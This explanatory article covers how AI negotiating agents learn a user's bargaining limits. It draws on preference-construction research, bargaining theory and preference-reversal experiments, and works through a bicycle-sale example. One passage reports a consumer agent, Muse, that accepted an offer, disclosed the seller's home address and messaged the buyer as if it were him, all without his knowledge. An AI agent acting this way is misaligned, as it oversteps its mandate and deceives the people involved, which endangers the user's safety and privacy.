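# How AI agents should learn a user's bargaining limits when the user's preferences form only when asked

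## What a negotiating agent must learn from its user, and why the answer may not exist yet

A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains with other people, or with their agents, on a user's behalf. It needs to know the worst deal the user would accept and how the user weighs one term of a deal against another, and it usually has to learn both by asking. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for any procedure that gets a person to express a value or preference, such as a single question, a choice between two options or a long interview. Psychologists have run experiments on elicitation since the 1960s, and much of what they found makes such an agent harder to design. People often have no answer ready and work one out in a way that depends on the question.

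A user asks an agent to sell a used bicycle, which a shop in town would buy today for $150. Before replying to the first interested buyer, the agent asks the user, "What is the least you would take?" The user has never thought about it and, after a few seconds, types "$200, I guess". It is unclear whether $200 reflects a preference the user already had or only those few seconds of thought.

Consumers already delegate errands of this kind. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that can negotiate for people, for example to sell a car for more money. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just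 over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can also make purchases, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

### Limits, targets, trade-offs and mandates

If no private buyer works out, the user can still take the shop's $150 or keep the bicycle. The better of these is the user's *no-deal alternative*, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The *reservation value*, or limit, is the worst deal the user would accept rather than have no deal. This is a seller's lowest acceptable price or a buyer's highest. *What is Reservation Price?*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends listing the plausible alternatives, estimating what each is worth, picking the best, and only then working out the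 limit.

The limit need not equal the shop's $150. Write *s* for the trouble of taking the bicycle to the shop, *k* for what keeping it would be worth to the user, and *d* for the trouble of dealing with a stranger from the internet, all in dollars. If these simply add up, the user's limit *R* is

R = max(150 − s, k) + d

Suppose the user would pay $10 to avoid the trip to the shop, values keeping the bicycle at $120, and would want an extra $25 for the bother of dealing with a stranger. If talks failed, the user would sell to the shop, which is worth $140 after the trip, so the limit is $165. If keeping the bicycle were worth $160, the user would keep it instead, and the limit would rise to $185. The agent can confirm the shop's $150 with a phone call, but it cannot look up *s*, *k* or *d*, and the user may never have put a figure on any of them.

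An *aspiration*, or target, is the result a negotiator hopes for, say $220 because a neighbour got that much for a similar bicycle. A review by Deborah Zetik and Alice Stuhlmacher, cited by the Program on Negotiation, found that negotiators with specific, challenging goals consistently did better than those with low or vague ones. But in ordinary talk, "I want $220 for it" can express either a target or a limit. An agent that records the $220 as a limit will turn down an offer of $200. If the user's limit was $165 and no other buyer comes, the user ends up at the shop and is $35 worse off.

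The buyer has a limit too. If a student would pay up to $210 and the seller's limit is $165, any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. These prices form the *range of possible agreement*, also called the "zone of possible agreement". If the student would pay at most $155, there is no such range, and the agent should let the sale fail.

Price is seldom the only term. The student might offer $190 tonight, or $205 in four days when a loan comes through. To choose between these offers, the agent needs to know the user's *trade-off* between money and time, meaning how much of one the user would give up for a gain in the other. If each day of waiting costs the user $5, the later offer is worth $185 today and the agent should take the $190. At $2 a day, the later offer is worth $197 and the agent should wait. When a deal has several terms, the limit is a package rather than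 a single number. In the Program on Negotiation's example of a job offer, the package is the lowest salary, benefits and responsibilities a candidate would accept. Usually many packages would be acceptable, since a higher salary can make up for worse benefits, and the agent can identify them only if it knows the trade-offs.

An agent's *principal* is the person it negotiates for, and its *mandate* is the set of limits, priorities and permissions that the principal gives it. A mandate can go wrong even when the price is fine. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day a buyer stood outside his house late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had accepted an offer, given out the address and messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" without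 Robb's knowledge. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that it was initially unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. Even an exact lowest price would not have determined who could learn Robb's address. The bicycle's owner could face the same problem, and might not think to give instructions about pickup arrangements until the agent raised them.

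### Two pictures of preference

An agent negotiating for a seller needs to know the lowest price the seller would accept. Online buyers already ask sellers for this figure. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, lists "What's the lowest you'll take?" among the routine messages from years of selling on Marketplace. A seller has good reason to mislead a buyer about the figure, but no such reason to mislead an agent that works for the seller and keeps it private. The seller can therefore answer the agent truthfully, provided they have a lowest price in mind.

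In one view of preferences, the user always has an answer, either a figure in mind or a feeling that a figure could express. *Knowing What You Want*, a chapter by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first published in 1980, calls this view "an article of faith" among people who study value judgments. Its adherents accept that opinions may not come in numbers, or even in words, but they hold that careful questioning can draw the opinions out and that the questions are neutral tools. Economists have traditionally taken preferences as fixed, as the legal scholar Claire Hill points out in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (2008). Their first formal theories of choice also assumed that people know every course of action and its consequences, notice the smallest difference between options, and can rank them all. Under those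 assumptions, a user could immediately tell the agent their exact limit.

The second picture is that people construct many of their preferences while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued for this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of about two decades of experiments. It opens with a baseball analogy that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used in 1990, in which three umpires explain how they call pitches, each illustrating a view of values. One calls them as he sees them. On this view, people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. Another calls them as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," meaning that a value forms only when someone asks for it. Tversky and Thaler thought this last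 view best fitted the experiments they had reviewed.

Suppose a user selling a bicycle has a limit of $165. If people know their own limits exactly, the user types "$165". If they can only estimate them, the user might report $150 on one day and $180 on another. Both views assume that the limit existed before the agent asked, which a third view denies. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build specific preferences from more basic values. The user may know that cash would help this month and that strangers at the door are unpleasant, but still have to turn those concerns into a price.

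Slovic described several ways people form a preference when asked for one. A user selling a bicycle might start from the $600 it once cost and adjust downward, which people tend to do imprecisely. Another user might decide based on the most important feature of an offer, such as how soon the money arrives. People also ignore what two options have in common, or bring in a new consideration (this buyer would look after the bicycle) that makes one option clearly better. Time pressure, the wording of the question and the form of answer it calls for all affect which method a person uses, and different methods can lead to different prices.

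Slovic wrote that preferences are "often" constructed, and he applied the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments. He argued that people facing such options do not read their preferences off a "master list". A dealer who sells ten bicycles a week probably does have something like a list, but someone selling their first bicycle in ten years is closer to Slovic's cases, because the sale is unfamiliar, though perhaps not as important. *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), a book with the same title as Slovic's article, traces the idea beyond psychology into law, marketing, philosophy, environmental policy and economics.

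The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested a stronger version of this view, that people pursue many goals that no common scale can measure, so perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". If so, people may be able to rank some pairs of options but not others. The bicycle's owner would take $250 and refuse $120, but at some prices in between would have no preference between selling and keeping it, however long anyone asked. An agent could then learn at most a range of prices, and would need some other basis for choosing a price within it.

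### What an agent assumes when it treats an answer as a fact

*Procedure invariance* is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Slovic explains it by comparison with weighing. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and naming a price for each is like using the sliding scale. With preferences, however, the two methods often give different results. People can even choose one option but put the higher price on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

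An agent that asks for a lowest price and then acts on it relies on invariance. If the user states a limit *L*, the agent accepts any offer of at least *L* and refuses anything lower. It is using a stated price to make a yes-or-no choice, which is justified only if the user would have made the same choice when shown the offer. With a limit of $200, the agent refuses the student's $190 without telling the user, who might have gladly accepted it on seeing the message.

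The agent could avoid this particular inference by relaying every offer to the user, but the user would then do much of the work the agent was supposed to save. The user would also still be answering a series of questions, whose wording and order could affect the answers. How much this matters depends on how much the user's limit varies with the method used to find it. If naming a price and choosing between offers give limits $3 apart, the agent can ignore the difference, but a $40 difference determines whether the bicycle sells.

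### Three reasons a stated limit can be wrong

The user may lack facts. Someone who does not know about the shop's offer might set a minimum of $100, and the agent could then accept $110 from a stranger even though the shop would pay $150. Someone who has seen only the price of a new model might set a minimum of $400 and find no buyer. The agent can often supply the missing facts faster than the user can. The two can therefore split the Program on Negotiation's steps, with the agent finding the alternatives and their prices and the user judging what they are worth. If the user cares only about money, the agent hardly needs to ask, because the shop's offer already fixes the limit at $150. Quoting prices carries a risk, though, because each one can pull the user's next answer toward it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

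Another user has a settled minimum but can't state it. This person would always refuse $160 and always accept $170, yet when asked for a minimum says "something fair", or says $200 after mistaking the question for one about the asking price. Better questions would help here, but more market data would not. The agent can explain what it means by a minimum and ask whether the user would accept specific offers. Because the minimum already exists, each further answer should bring the agent's estimate closer to it.

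The user may also have no settled wish. Someone can need cash, dislike having strangers at the door and be fond of the bicycle without these feelings determining whether the limit should be $165 or $185. More information would not settle the choice, and neither would sharper questions, because there is no limit yet to measure. Such a user needs help forming a limit they will still accept on reflection. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. They wanted survey designers to work as "architects" of a defensible value instead of "archaeologists" uncovering one, and they recommended breaking a complex value into its dimensions and then combining them. For the bicycle, the agent would ask separately about the trip to the shop, the worth of keeping the bicycle and the bother of dealing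 with a stranger, then show the user how these add up to a limit.

An agent that helps in this way also influences the result. Slovic recounts that the philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty in medicine. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor informs them, describes the options and asks what they want, the doctor influences the outcome. MacLean thought doctors should use this influence consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

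A limit can be mistaken even if the user had none before being asked. There is no earlier figure to check the $200 against, but the facts still set bounds within which the user's preference determines the limit. While the shop's offer stands, a limit of $100 makes no sense for almost any seller, since the shop pays more for about the same trouble. In the arithmetic above, a user who cannot decide whether keeping the bicycle is worth $120 or $160 is undecided between limits of $165 and $185. Indecision between $100 and $140 would not change the limit, because the shop remains the better alternative throughout.

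An agent cannot tell from the number alone which of these problems produced it. It could mention the shop's offer and see whether the user's answer changes, then ask in a different form ("Would you take $180 tonight?") and see whether the reply fits the limit already given. If the answers differ widely and no new fact explains the difference, that would suggest the user has no settled preference. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a user who has just said $200 may turn down $180 only to be consistent, and by the third question may have formed a firm limit they didn't have at the first.

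## Bargaining theory: how an error in the limit changes the deal

If a user names $200 as a limit and a minute later agrees to $180, the agent does not know the limit to within $20. Whether it should ask again depends on how much that uncertainty could cost the user. Bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how two parties divide the gains from a deal, gives a way to calculate this cost. The result depends heavily on how the agent uses the limit. In the examples below, an agent that uses the limit only to turn down bad offers can be off by $30 and lose the user about $2 on average. If the agent also uses the limit to bargain, the same error can cost more than six times as much.

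### The limit as a point of indifference

To calculate with the limit, let *U* measure how well off the user is. A seller's limit *R* is then the price that solves

U(selling at R) = U(no deal)

At *R* the user does not care which happens. The earlier formula for the bicycle is the special case in which everything has a dollar value.

If the talks fail, the user could wait for another buyer instead of taking the shop's $150. Lax (1985), in *Optimal Search in Negotiation Analysis*, argues that when finding buyers takes effort, time and money, the value of continuing to search should set the seller's limit with any one buyer. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, a survey of the economics of searching, give the rule for calculating that limit. The seller should accept any offer at least as good as what they can expect from searching further, after search costs. The limit is therefore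 the price at which the expected gain from one more search equals its cost.

Suppose each new buyer costs the user *c* dollars in time and bother and makes one offer, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $300. The chance that the offer beats *R* is (300 − R)/200, and when it does, it beats it by (300 − R)/2 on average. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the cost gives

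(300 − R)² / 400 = c, so R = 300 − 20√c

If finding each buyer costs $25, the user's limit is $200. Half of all buyers offer at least that much, so the user meets two on average before selling, spends $50 on finding them and sells for an average of $250, which leaves $200. If each buyer costs $36 to find, the limit falls to $180. Above $56.25 a buyer, searching is worth less than the $150 that the shop down the road pays, and the shop becomes the better fallback. So the user who typed "$200, I guess" may have been right, even with the shop's offer available.

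McMillan and Rothschild also show that the limit rises when offers are more spread out, since a searcher can accept the high ones and refuse the low ones. The limit stays constant only while the searcher's situation does. If a user has to move out on Friday, their limit falls during the week, and an agent that asked on Monday will be using an outdated one. The agent might do better to ask what the user would lose by waiting another day, then estimate the likely offers itself.

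Software can also make searching take much less effort, because one agent can talk to many people at once. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) models a company that has to buy one item before a deadline and can send agents to several sellers at once, all with the same maximum price. If each seller would accept that maximum with probability 0.5, three simultaneous negotiations give an 87.5% chance of at least one acceptance. To get the same chance with only one seller, the company would have to raise its maximum. Xu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions on how sellers' limits vary, the best maximum never rises as the number of negotiations grows. By the same logic, an agent in contact with ten possible buyers for the bicycle can hold out for a higher price than an agent with one.

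Xu and Zhu's program calculates a maximum price from what a purchase is worth to the company and what failing to buy would cost. This maximum balances a lower price against the risk of no purchase. Xu and Zhu call it a walk-away price, but it is below the price at which the company would be indifferent between buying and not buying. A user's agent could likewise use the user's limit to calculate a different number to bargain with.

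### When the agent uses the limit only to refuse

An invented example shows how much a wrong limit costs. The user doesn't want to keep the bicycle, expects no other buyers, and finds the trip to the shop exactly as tiresome as dealing with a stranger. These inconveniences cancel out, so the true limit is $150. One buyer makes a single final offer, equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300, and the agent accepts if the offer is at least the stated limit *L*.

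If the user states the true limit, the agent accepts 75% of offers. These average $225, which is $75 better than no deal, so the expected gain is 0.75 × $75 = $56.25. If the user states $120 by mistake, the agent also accepts offers between $120 and $150. Those make up 15% of all offers and leave the user $15 worse off on average, which costs 0.15 × $15 = $2.25. If the user states $180, the agent refuses offers between $150 and $180 that would have left the user $15 better off on average, and this also costs $2.25. Either error reduces the expected gain to $54.00. For any stated limit in the range,

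expected gain = [150² − (L − 150)²] / 400

The cost of an error grows with the square of its size, and a $60 error costs $9.00. Small errors cost little because they change the agent's decision only on offers near the true limit, where the user hardly cares whether the sale goes through.

Some individual losses are larger than the average. A user who states a limit of $180 and is offered $179 misses a $29 gain. The figures also assume that offers are spread evenly over a wide range. If every buyer would offer between $150 and $180, a user who stated a limit of $180 would lose almost every sale.

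### When the stated limit also sets the price

Suppose instead that the agent tells the buyer's agent the stated limit, the buyer's agent truthfully gives the buyer's limit, and the two settle on the price halfway between. McMillan and Rothschild note that standard bargaining theory predicts an equal division of the gain when neither side has another trading partner, both are equally patient, and offers follow one another quickly.

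Let the buyer's limit be equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $300. A sale happens if it is at least *L*. The chance of that is (300 − L)/200, and the average price is then (300 + 3L)/4. Subtracting the true limit of $150 from the price and multiplying by the chance of a sale gives

expected gain = 3(300 − L)(L − 100) / 800

The table compares the two ways of using the number. The chance of a sale is the same in both.

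| Stated limit | Chance of a sale | Average price, buyer's final offer | Expected gain, buyer's final offer | Average price, split difference | Expected gain, split difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 90% | $210.00 | $54.00 | $165.00 | $13.50 |
| $150 | 75% | $225.00 | $56.25 | $187.50 | $28.13 |
| $180 | 60% | $240.00 | $54.00 | $210.00 | $36.00 |
| $200 | 50% | $250.00 | $50.00 | $225.00 | $37.50 |

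When the two agents split the difference, understating the limit by $30 cuts the user's expected gain by more than half. Overstating it by $30 raises the gain by almost $8. Stating any figure between $150 and $250 gives the user a larger expected gain than stating the true limit, and $200 gives the largest.

Each extra dollar on the stated limit raises the price by 50 cents in every sale that still happens, but it also drives away the buyers whose limits lie just below the new figure. When the stated limit is $150, losing those buyers doesn't hurt the user, because selling to them would have brought no gain. At $200, each of those sales would have brought a $50 gain, and losing them exactly offsets the higher price from everyone else.

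A real improvement in the fallback has a similar effect. In the model of search and bargaining McMillan and Rothschild describe, a bargainer whose fallback improves by a dollar gets 50 cents more from the deal. In the model in *The Role of External Search in Bilateral Bargaining*, either party can respond to disagreement by looking for an outside offer, and the better searcher gets the better deal. An agent that finds a second shop paying $170 therefore has an honest reason to ask for more.

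### Why bargainers misstate their limits

Overstatement was especially profitable in that example because the buyer was honest, but real buyers also have reason to misstate their limits. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses what happens when both sides do. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher, the sale goes ahead, and in the version that later writers use most, the price is halfway between the two offers. Otherwise there is no sale.

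*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, with every limit equally likely, a seller with limit *v* asks 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit *w* offers 2w/3 + 1/12. If 0 stands for $100 and 1 for $300, the bicycle's owner, whose limit is $150, asks about $183. A student with a limit of $210 offers $190, and they trade at about $187. A student with a limit of $190 would offer only about $177, so the sale would fail even though any price between $150 and $190 would have suited both.

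In this equilibrium a sale happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, here $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other bargaining rules achieve a larger average total gain in this example. More generally, they proved that if the two ranges of possible limits overlap and each side knows only its own limit, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss. The best rules realise 84% of the possible gains in the example with evenly spread limits (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*).

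Ausubel and colleagues point out that bargainers misstate their limits more when a sale is more likely. For example, a seller with a limit of $100 asks $150, while a seller with a limit of $250 asks $250. They also report a result by Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams that misstatement shrinks roughly in proportion as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The general impossibility result also has exceptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that money and the object contribute separately to a trader's welfare, and found that fully efficient trade is possible if what people want does not depend too strongly on their private information.

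Part of Myerson and Satterthwaite's reasoning applies directly to a person and their own agent. They imagine a coordinator who asks both traders in confidence for their true limits, then makes the offers each would have made in equilibrium. Neither trader has a reason to lie, because the coordinator already does the overstating or understating for them. A negotiating agent can do the same for its user. If a seller tells the agent their limit is $150, it asks for $183, and the seller would gain nothing by claiming a limit of $180. But if the agent uses the stated limit as its bargaining position, a seller who understands this should overstate it, and the agent would no longer know which offers the seller would be glad to take. A user therefore has a reason to mislead their own agent unless it keeps the limit private and bargains from a separate number.

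Keeping the limit separate from the figure given to the other side also greatly reduces the loss from elicitation errors. When the buyer is honest and the price splits the difference, the best figure to give is 100 + 2R/3, where R is the limit. An agent that believes the limit is $120 would give $180, and one that believes it is $180 would give $220. Either figure yields an expected gain of $36.00, which is $1.50 below the best possible result. Passing on the mistaken $120 unchanged would yield an expected gain of only $13.50. Against a buyer who also misstates, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, the expected gain is $25.00 with the right limit and $22.75 with a $30 error in either direction. This $2.25 loss is the same as in the example with the buyer's final offer.

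### Choosing offers when the limit is known

An agent that knows the limit still has to decide what price to ask. It could post one price and refuse to move. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, found that a seller who can commit to a firm price does better than by haggling in any form. For the bicycle, the best firm price is $225, halfway between the limit and $300. At that price, the bicycle sells 37.5% of the time, so the expected gain is $28.13, compared with $25.00 from the sealed offers. An agent that posted the limit as its price would gain nothing, even if the limit was accurate.

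A firm price works only if buyers believe the seller will stick to it, and a private seller with one bicycle may struggle to convince them. Sealed offers have the same weakness. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in about 22% of cases the offers reveal that a sale would benefit both sides, but the rules forbid it. A seller's agent would then have reason to reply with a lower price, and buyers who expected this would hold out for it.

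Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, worked out the best series of offers for an agent that has several rounds and knows the value of its fallback, the value of each possible deal, and how likely the other side is to accept each deal. Their algorithm builds the series by repeatedly adding the offer that most improves the expected result. The agent then makes these offers in order from most to least preferred. They prove that no other series gives a better expected result, provided the chances of acceptance stay the same throughout the talks.

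In their example, Bo is choosing a restaurant with a friend. Bo values sushi at 0.9, Italian food at 0.5 and fast food at 0.3, and thinks the friend would accept them with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 90%. If Bo has time for only one proposal and no fallback, Bo should propose fast food, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A better fallback can make it worth risking a refusal. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, the best proposal becomes sushi, with an expected value of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34, against 0.29 for fast food.

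The same calculation shows how a wrong limit can change an agent's offers. Suppose the agent can ask $260, $220 or $180 for the bicycle and expects the buyer to agree with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. If it can make one proposal and has the correct limit of $150, it asks $220, and the user's expected gain is $35. If it believes the limit is $120, it asks $180, and the user's expected gain falls to $27. If it believes the limit is $180, it still asks $220, so the user loses nothing. If the agent can make two proposals and has the correct limit, it asks $260 and then $220, for an expected gain of $50. If it believes the limit is $120, it asks $220 and then $180, for an expected gain of $48.50. The second proposal reduces the expected loss from this error from $8 to $1.50 because the agent now tries a higher price before asking $180.

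Language models that received their limits in advance have done well by opening with high prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models, all since superseded, over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. The most successful model opened far above the seller's limit and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Five models are too few to generalise from with confidence, and all five had instructions that recommended aggressive openings, but the result fits the theory's advice to keep the opening price well away from the limit.

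The models also rarely broke their limits. When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a price on the wrong side of its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, sellers did so in at most 2.3%. Agents that follow their limits this closely will also follow a limit that is wrong.

A limit that changes during the talks causes a different problem. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) notes that methods for planning concessions generally assume a fixed limit. In freight brokerage, where prices change by the hour, an agent that recalculates its plan can make a worse offer than its previous one, which the other side takes as bad faith. The bicycle's owner could cause the same problem by raising the limit from $150 to $200 after the agent has offered to sell at $190.

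### A limit that exists before the question

All of these calculations start from an existing limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that both traders know their own valuations when bargaining begins. Florijn and colleagues take the value of the fallback as given, and Bergemann and colleagues wrote each limit into the model's instructions. The limit does change in the freight case, but in response to the market.

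The arithmetic still applies when a user has no exact limit. Suppose that, on reflection, a user could settle on any limit from $150 to $180. An agent that only accepts or refuses a final offer could use $165. Whichever limit the user later settled on, the error would be at most $15 and the average loss at most 56 cents. Pressing the user for an exact figure would hardly be worth their time.

The arithmetic is less help when asking about the limit changes it. Suppose a user would have settled on a limit of $150, but after being asked "Would you take $180?" sincerely refuses anything lower. If the agent follows the new limit exactly, it makes no error by that standard. Measured against the original $150 limit, however, the user loses $2.25 on average if the buyer makes a single final offer, and gains almost $8 if the agents split the difference. The equation that defines *R* can't determine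 which limit to use as the standard, because it assumes the user's preferences are fixed before anyone asks.

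## Experiments on the form of the question: choosing, pricing, buying and selling

A question that moves a seller's limit from $150 to $180 changes the deal, but an agent needs to worry about such shifts only if they happen in practice. Psychologists have looked for them most often with small bets. A bet is convenient because two lines can fully describe it and a participant can choose, price, buy or sell it within the same hour.

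### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students about pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Either bet would earn an average of about $3.95 per play. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If procedure invariance held, students would also set the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

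The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students later asked more for the long shot. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated what random slips alone would produce, and no rate of slips fitted the results. Indifference does not explain the contradictions either, because students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their preference at 3.1 out of 4 on average, whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

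These bets were imaginary, so the researchers tested 14 more students one at a time with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student answered every question three times, and before the third answer the experimenter reminded them of their first two. Six students still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 on all three occasions. But he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time this cycle was repeated. Economists call such a person a "money pump".

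The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump, while two insisted that both answers reflected their real feelings. Many users might therefore revise an answer if an agent pointed out that it conflicted with another. But the interviewer pressed harder when a student resisted, so pressure may have influenced some revisions more than reflection did.

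Casino gamblers behaved much like the students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. One pair of bets offered an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips or a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79, with each chip worth 25 cents. Of the patrons who chose the safe bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot.

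Economists took the result as a threat because their theories assume that a person has one ranking of the options. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to discredit it as a finding about economic behaviour. Slovic recounts that they listed 13 possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, checked for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Robert Reilly then put the money on a desk in front of each participant and raised the possible losses, which made the reversal rate somewhat lower than Grether and Plott's.

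Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A bicycle dealer works in somewhat similar conditions, but someone with one bicycle to sell does it only once, and may never find out that a different question would have produced a different limit.

### Which of the two answers is out of line

A person who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher may have asked too much for the long shot or too little for the safe bet, or their choices may be circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash as a third option.

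Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then asks them to choose between each bet and a certain $5. If they prefer the $5 to the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they prefer the safe bet to the $5, they underpriced the safe bet. But if they prefer the long shot to the $5, and the $5 to the safe bet, their choices are circular, because they first chose the safe bet over the long shot.

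Between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals. Of these, 10% involved circular choices, and in the other 90% pricing and choosing disagreed. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals.

The experiment found the same pattern in choices between delayed payments, which involved no gambling. Participants compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years, and 74% chose the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% gave a higher figure for the later one. Real deals often contain similar trade-offs, such as a higher price from a buyer who needs time to pay.

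*Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found reversals at a similar rate for delayed payments, even after adjusting for how variable and imprecise people's answers are, but it disputes the 1990 explanation. It found many more circular choices than that explanation allows, and people priced both payments higher than their own choices implied.

The disagreement affects how much an agent should trust choices over prices. "Overpriced" means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied, and Slovic warns against treating the choice as the true preference. An agent still has a practical reason to favour choices, because it must accept or refuse offers, and a question such as "Would you take $180 tonight?" closely resembles that decision. But if choices are often circular, an agent that asks a user to compare offers in pairs could reach different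 conclusions depending on which pairs it showed.

### Why a price and a choice give different weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, but not far enough. The safe bet's $4 prize needs almost no adjustment, while the riskier bet's $16 prize needs a large one. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. A further experiment with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets supported this account. Differences in the amounts to win were associated with differences in prices but not in choices, and the reverse was true for the amounts to lose.

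Psychologists later generalized the idea as *scale compatibility*, the principle that a feature of an option gets more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. If the answer has to be in dollars, people attend more to dollars and need extra mental steps to convert anything else. In one test that Slovic describes, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money. Eye movements also fit this account. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) compared money valuations with a version of the task that avoided money, and found that changing the task shifted where people looked.

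Another explanation concerns which feature matters most to the person. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a number that would make the two programmes equally attractive, a task called *matching*. Someone who writes $40 million as the cost of the safer programme would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured saving more lives.

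This is the *prominence effect*, in which the more important feature counts for more in choosing than in matching. People can choose a programme because it saves more lives, without deciding how much a life is worth, whereas matching requires them to set an exact rate of exchange. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same difference with features such as price and quality. Judgments of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, the money values they gave resembled matching, and ratings on a scale fell in between.

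Scale compatibility and prominence can lead to different predictions about a sale. The student's offers for the bicycle are $190 tonight or $205 in four days. If the agent asks how much immediate cash each offer is worth to the user, scale compatibility predicts that the user will give the larger sum too much weight and the wait too little. The agent might then hold out for the $205 when the user, shown both offers, would have taken the $190. But if the user cares most about money, prominence predicts that money will count for more when the user chooses than when the user prices the offers. The result would then depend on the size of each effect.

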